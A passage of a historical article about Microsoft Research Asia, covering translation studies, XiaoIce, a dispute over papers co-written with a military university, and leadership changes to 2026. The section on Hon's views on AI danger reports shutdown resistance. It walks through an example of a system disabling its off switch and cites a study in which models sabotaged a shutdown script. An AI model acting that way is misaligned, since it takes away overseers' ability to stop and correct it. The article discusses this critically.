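In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between the two translations, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. Some translators checked the translations' accuracy against the Chinese, and others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

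| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Only the first row, the one closest to Microsoft's test, shows a statistical tie. Reading whole articles exposed mistakes that are not visible in single sentences. In one six-sentence story about an app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names, one beginning with "Twitter".

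*Attaining the Unattainable?*, by Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), found that half of the test sentences had originally been in English. The contest's organisers had had them translated into Chinese, so the system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. The human translation was clearly better on sentences first written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on the others. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings for only the sentences of Chinese origin, the human translation was again significantly better.

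The two groups later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were the machine's and which were the professional's. The machine made at least one error in 118 sentences and the professional in 81. These studies were small, with two to four raters in many of the comparisons, but their results agree, and the reanalysis of Microsoft's ratings does not depend on new raters.

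The claim does not hold for professional translation, but a weaker version might. The 2020 study also included a second human translation, which an editor had heavily polished for fluency, and professional raters found no significant difference in accuracy between it and the machine's. So the system was about as accurate as some paid translations and far better than the public translation systems of 2017.

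Menezes said his team could apply the new methods to Microsoft's commercial translators. The tested system was unlikely to become a product, because running nine large models on every sentence would have been expensive.

### Bing, OneDrive and Excel

Eckel wrote in February 2015 that Microsoft was already using the image group's work in Bing image search and in OneDrive, its online storage service. OneDrive had begun to label photographs automatically, so that users could search their own pictures for "dogs", "beach" or "whiteboard". Douglas Pearce, a Microsoft program manager, described the feature in a blog post. To explain how it worked, he referred readers to an article about an earlier method from the same researchers, which sped up object detection by as much as 100 times. The feature was therefore probably based more on that 2014 work than on the record-breaking system announced the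 same week.

Microsoft said in December 2015 that the researchers were also already using residual networks to improve Project Oxford, a set of tools that let outside developers add image and speech recognition to their own apps. In these statements, Microsoft named the products and the researchers, which is more detail than it usually gives, but it did not say how much better the products became.

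Linn's article lists Office among the products to which the lab contributed "key elements" but does not name those elements. The best-documented case is Ideas in Excel, a feature that analyzes a spreadsheet and suggests charts, trends and outliers. FM magazine's *Ideas for data analysis in Excel* (2020) recommends it for people with more data than they can easily make sense of. Microsoft Research says that a Beijing project called Spreadsheet Intelligence was the research behind the feature, and that the lab transferred the technology in close collaboration.

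*QuickInsights* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2019), written by five researchers at Microsoft Research in Beijing, describes a related method. Most earlier tools searched for one type of pattern at a time. QuickInsights gives different types a common definition, so that one program can search for all of them. In a table of sales by region, product and month, it might find that one region dominates sales and that another region's sales have started to decline.

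The lab's contribution to Excel is well supported, but the role of the QuickInsights algorithm in Ideas in Excel is a reasonable guess. Power BI, Microsoft's separate product for business analysis, has a feature called Quick Insights, so the method may have reached users there first. Dongmei Zhang, who co-wrote the QuickInsights paper, also has published work that Microsoft Research links to the spreadsheet project.

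### XiaoIce

The most popular Chinese product that Microsoft associated with Hon was XiaoIce, a chatbot designed for company and conversation. Microsoft opened its beta version to all users on 29 May 2014, more than three months before Baidu announced Zhang's move, so XiaoIce began under Zhang's chairmanship. (Microsoft's *Big dreams behind Xiaoice*, an interview with Hon, wrongly dates the launch to 2015.)

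According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Cortana's Chattier Little Sister Loose in China*, the developers indexed more than seven million public conversations from the web to make XiaoIce's Chinese sound natural. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a later system in which one component kept track of the conversation and chose between general chat and more than 230 skills, such as recommending a film or comforting the user. Another component estimated the user's mood and intentions so that XiaoIce could adapt its replies. In China the designers gave XiaoIce the personality of an 18-year-old girl.

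The stated aim was for users to form long-term emotional connections with XiaoIce. The team measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation and reported 23, which it said was higher than for other chatbots or for conversations between people. It took the average over one to six months because a bot can lengthen a single chat by asking people what they mean, but people then stop coming back. This is a sensible measure of whether people keep talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the conversations are good for them. The paper also reports more than 660 million "active users", meaning people who had subscribed.

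Most of the evidence suggests that the group's engineers developed XiaoIce. Synced's *Popular Microsoft Chatbot XiaoIce Gains Independence as a New Company* (2020) names the Software Technology Center Asia as the developer, and Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot* places Di Li, XiaoIce's general manager, at the same center. That center succeeded Hon's Search Technology Center. The XiaoIce paper doesn't list the Beijing lab as an affiliation for any of its four authors. It lists two at Microsoft in Beijing, one at Microsoft Research in Redmond, and Harry Shum at Microsoft in Redmond.

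*How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (Vanian, 2016) gives the one conflicting account, reporting that XiaoIce started as an experiment in Microsoft's research department and that the team behind the voice assistant Cortana helped develop it. The article draws on a talk by Peter Lee and does not identify the laboratory involved. The Beijing lab may well have supplied parts of the system, since XiaoIce used speech and image recognition, but no source identifies any.

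Hon promoted XiaoIce at the lab's annual conference in 2015, where he demonstrated it. He told Linn that a search engine could become "more like your chatting buddy", remembering a question for a few days and sending further information as it appeared. In July 2020 Microsoft announced that it would spin XiaoIce off as an independent company under Li and Shum, license the technology to the new company and keep a stake in it.

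## Hon's views on AI danger, disputes over research in China, and the handover, 2018 to 2026

While promoting products such as XiaoIce, Hon also argued in public that people should not fear AI. He gave his reasons most fully in the November 2018 podcast with Microsoft Research and repeated many of them in *When AI meets HI* (human intelligence), an undated Microsoft interview.

### Why Hon did not fear machines

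Hon's argument in the podcast has five steps:

1. Living things fight for survival and resources because their genes drive them to.
2. A machine has no life and no genes, so it has no such drive.
3. A machine does only what people program it to do.
4. If a machine does harm, the source of the harm must therefore be a human being.
5. So society should regulate people and not worry about the machine.

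The interviewer suggested that someone might misuse a system that someone else had designed for a good purpose. Hon replied that the danger would still come from people. In the other interview he compared a machine without a programmer to a dead horse. He also thought people misread Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because all laws apply to humans. He attributed films about killer robots to a fear of being outsmarted, and said people should see AI as they see tractors and aeroplanes, which are also stronger than we are.

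The weak point is the second step, because a machine may not need genes to act as if it wanted to survive. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a system that plans well enough will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers take care to prevent it. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off because it can't win games while off.

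For example, suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch without losing points. A system that always picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody designed it to preserve itself. The designers could subtract 0.2 for touching the switch, which would lower the expected score for disabling it to 0.8. But they would have to think of this in advance, and the system might find another way to avoid shutdown, one the penalty doesn't cover.

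There is now some experimental evidence for this. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that a script would soon shut down their computer. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) they report that several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the script to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions of the test, this happened up to 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, and the set-up was artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. No designer had asked for the behaviour, which the models may have picked up from human writing.

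Hon nearly acknowledged this problem when he said in the podcast that most AI was a black box and that researchers had barely begun to work out why a system gives the answers it does. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is a bad human designer behind every bad machine, because a system that its designers cannot explain can cause harm they neither intended nor foresaw.

Hon's point about human responsibility still holds despite the objection. People decide to train and release a system, and the law can hold them accountable in a way that it cannot hold a machine. But regulating those people still involves worrying about the machine, because sensible rules would require them to test how it behaves and keep the ability to stop it.

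### Creativity and co-evolution

Hon's optimism also rested on his view of what people are good at. He gave a talk, mostly in China, on the "co-evolution" of AI and human intelligence. When he started in the field, he thought of intelligence partly as memory and fast, accurate calculation. Computers became so much better at both that people stopped trying to compete with them, and he came to see human intelligence as mainly creativity and problem-solving. In his view, progress in AI therefore teaches people about themselves and frees them to work on harder problems.

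His main example was Einstein, who had almost no data and whose hypotheses were still hard for physicists to check a century later, even with modern equipment. Hon said that AI needs huge amounts of data and that people still have to supply the algorithms. In the other interview, he called computers the best left brain ever, for logic, and humans the best right brain, for creativity, judgment and wisdom.

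That division looks much less secure since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hon's own account is another reason for caution, because he had already changed his mind once about which abilities were distinctively human, after machines acquired the earlier ones.

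### The papers with a military university

Five months after the podcast, the lab faced a dispute about people misusing technology, a danger Hon did recognise. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that researchers at the lab had written three papers with authors affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology, which China's top military body controls. The papers came out between March and November 2018. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*.

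The newspaper said one paper presented a way to recreate "detailed environmental maps" by analysing human faces. It did not name the paper, but the description fits *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction*, by Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2018). Yi and Zhu listed affiliations with both the military university and Simon Fraser University in Canada. A third author was at Simon Fraser, and the fourth, Stephen Lin, was at Microsoft Research in Beijing.

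The newspaper's phrase is a little misleading. In computer graphics, an environment map records the light that reaches a point from each direction, and artists use such maps to light a virtual object so that it matches a photograph. Skin is slightly shiny, and the different parts of a curved face reflect light from different directions. The researchers trained a deep network to separate these highlights from the rest of the face, then traced the reflections back to find where the light came from. Because they had few training images with known answers, they also tuned the network on sets of real photographs, each set showing one person, whose underlying skin colour should stay the same across the set.

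Pedro Domingos, an AI professor at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that an intelligence agency could use the system on pictures of people to learn something about where they were. This is possible in principle, but skin reflects its surroundings poorly, so the method would probably reveal little more than a window or a row of lamps.

Another of the papers was about machine reading, in which a computer answers questions about a text. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, said the government could use such methods for censorship. This seems the more realistic worry, although it applies to nearly all research on language.

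Other critics were concerned about China's treatment of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the news agency AFP that the methods in the joint papers could be contributing to the crackdown there, since the authorities were using facial recognition (AFP, in Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). This is a weak criticism of the lighting paper, because the method does not identify anyone.

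The objection to the partnership itself is stronger. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said the papers raised red flags because of both their authors and the technology. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft Research also ran "tech clubs" for students at several Chinese universities with military links, including this one. Feldstein (2019) noted later that month in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy* that two US senators had publicly condemned the collaboration.

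Microsoft replied that its researchers do fundamental research with leading scholars around the world, that the work complied fully with US and local laws, and that the company publishes it so everyone can benefit. Andy Chun, a computer scientist at City University of Hong Kong, similarly told AFP that the authors were in effect showing the whole world how to reproduce their results. Neither news report quotes Hon.

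The defence is valid but incomplete. The Chinese military could have read the papers whoever wrote them, so it gained no secret results from them. But people who work together also pass on skills and habits that never appear in a paper, and the lab had always presented its university ties as a way to train researchers. Microsoft later moved closer to its critics' position. By January 2024 it was blocking the lab from hiring or working with students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military, according to a New York Times article that tech4sn's *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024) reproduces.

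### Zhou takes over the lab, and Wang the group

Microsoft announced on its WeChat account on 27 July 2021 that Lidong Zhou was the lab's new managing director, according to *Microsoft Research Asia Promotes Scientist Zhou Lidong to President* (Liu, 2021). Microsoft Research posted the announcement in English on 2 August, so some sources date the change to August.

Zhou specializes in distributed systems, in which many computers work as one and the whole keeps running when some of them fail. He joined Microsoft in 2002 after a doctorate at Cornell, worked at its research labs in Silicon Valley and Redmond, and was Hon's assistant managing director in Beijing. Microsoft Research credits him with leading projects that support Microsoft's search engine, cloud systems and AI infrastructure. A systems researcher was a sensible choice at a time when progress in AI depended increasingly on training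 one model on thousands of processors, although Microsoft did not give this as a reason. By then the lab had a site in Shanghai as well as Beijing, and Zhou took charge of both.

Hon remained chairman of the Asia-Pacific R&D Group until 2022, when Yongdong Wang, a former vice-president for search engineering at Yahoo, succeeded him. According to Microsoft's *Dr. Yongdong Wang*, Wang joined the company in 2009 to run Hon's old Search Technology Center, became the first head of that center's successor in 2011 and was the group's chief technology officer from 2014.

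| From | Director of the lab | Chairman of the group |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Hsiao-Wuen Hon | Ya-Qin Zhang |
| 2014 | Hsiao-Wuen Hon | Hsiao-Wuen Hon |
| July 2021 | Lidong Zhou | Hsiao-Wuen Hon |
| 2022 | Lidong Zhou | Yongdong Wang |
| 28 September 2026 | Lidong Zhou | Qi Zhang |

Wang was the first chairman who had not previously directed the lab. The change probably mattered less than it might seem, because the joint post had had little visible effect on technology transfer, and Zhou became the group's chief scientist. But the group was now led by someone whose main job was to build products.

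Before he left Microsoft, Hon set up the Microsoft Innovation Partnership Center, which Microsoft Research describes as a way to advance AI solutions by working with industry. He retired in 2024, according to the proxy statement that the American chip company Ambarella (2026) sent its shareholders. Fintool's *Hsiao-Wuen Hon*, an automated summary of the previous year's statement, gives 2023. The later date is more likely to be right because it comes from a company whose board Hon has sat on since August 2017, when he was still running the lab. He is also on the board of the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek and is a visiting professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

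### Limits on research and moves abroad

Zhou inherited a lab whose future was in doubt. Five people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that Microsoft had debated what to do with the lab for several years, according to a January 2024 Times article quoted in the newsletter The Abacus. If so, the debate may well have begun under Hon. The five described hypothetical risks that China might hack or infiltrate the lab, or that the lab's researchers might leave for Chinese companies that work closely with the government. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, responded to the news by calling on Microsoft to shut the lab down, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* (2024).

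Microsoft kept the lab open but restricted its research. The company told The New York Times that it limited the lab's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (artificially generated images, sound and video). The newspaper's sources said that in autumn 2023 Microsoft also kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4, the most advanced model from its partner OpenAI. Researchers at the lab's outpost in Vancouver could use OpenAI's systems and the computing power they needed. The lack of early access probably hindered AI researchers in China more than the limits on topics did, since it affected work in almost every part of the field.

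The Vancouver site had already caused a public argument. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the lab was seeking visas to move top AI researchers there from Beijing, and that up to 40 people could be affected. *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Microsoft disputed this and said it would staff the new lab from its sites around the world. A rumour then spread that the whole lab was leaving China, and the lab flatly denied it (Pandaily, *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada*, 2023). The denial was accurate, but the Financial Times report's central claim seems to have been accurate too. In August 2026 two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing the lab and had decided instead to relocate some of its top people (full Reuters account in The Standard,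 *Microsoft retreats in China*).

A larger round of moves in 2024 seems to have involved mainly the group's engineers. Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* reports that about 700 to 800 staff received offers to move abroad, most of them Chinese engineers working on cloud computing. Reuters later gave the number as 1,000 and reported that only about a third accepted. The group had roughly 7,000 engineers at the time, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Offering Relocation Out Of China For AI, Cloud Engineers*. If the Reuters figures are right and all of these people belonged to the group, about one in seven of its engineers received an offer and about one in 20 accepted. Many senior engineers instead went to Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

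### Retreat in China and growth elsewhere

Reuters reported that Microsoft had closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China in five years, and had considered leaving the market in 2023. Microsoft said in 2024 that China accounted for 1.5% of its revenue. It stayed partly because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and partly to keep its access to Chinese engineers. Microsoft did not answer Reuters' questions about these deliberations, but said it remained committed to the Chinese market.

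The US and Chinese governments both contributed to the retreat. US export controls on chips and AI models kept advanced technology from Microsoft's engineers in China. The Chinese government has steered its departments towards domestic software since 2017. Rules on moving data between the two countries added to the difficulty. In June 2026 Microsoft was cutting hundreds of cloud jobs in mainland China, according to *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026).

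Meanwhile the lab, which was only in China for most of Hon's time, has spread to other countries. Besides Vancouver, it now has sites in Tokyo and Singapore. According to Microsoft Research's *One year in* (2026), the Singapore lab has built ties with government, universities and industry since its launch a year earlier.

Not all of this was due to the change of director. Hon left a lab with close ties to Chinese universities and thousands of former staff and interns, many of them in Chinese industry. In 2018 he called this a win for Microsoft, for the industry and for China. In 2024, people who knew about Microsoft's internal debate described the movement of researchers to some Chinese companies as a security risk. Hon had helped to build the network, but worsening relations between Washington and Beijing turned it into a liability.

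Politics does not explain every departure. The four researchers who wrote the residual-network paper had all left the lab long before the restrictions. Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's business in China until 2021, told Reuters that the company had reduced its attrition there from roughly 17% in the mid-2010s to under 10%. So Microsoft had a serious problem keeping people in the middle of Hon's tenure, but apparently controlled it for a while. The newer problem is that some researchers can get better equipment for their work by leaving either Microsoft or China.

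On 28 September 2026 Microsoft named Qi Zhang chairman of the Asia-Pacific R&D Group, and Wang retired. Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026) reports that Zhang joined Microsoft in the United States in 2002 and moved to the engineering center in Asia in 2010, where he built up the search-advertising team. He became the group's chief technology officer in 2022, according to Microsoft, and head of the Software Technology Center Asia in 2026. Like Wang, he came from the engineering side. Zhou continues to run the lab.
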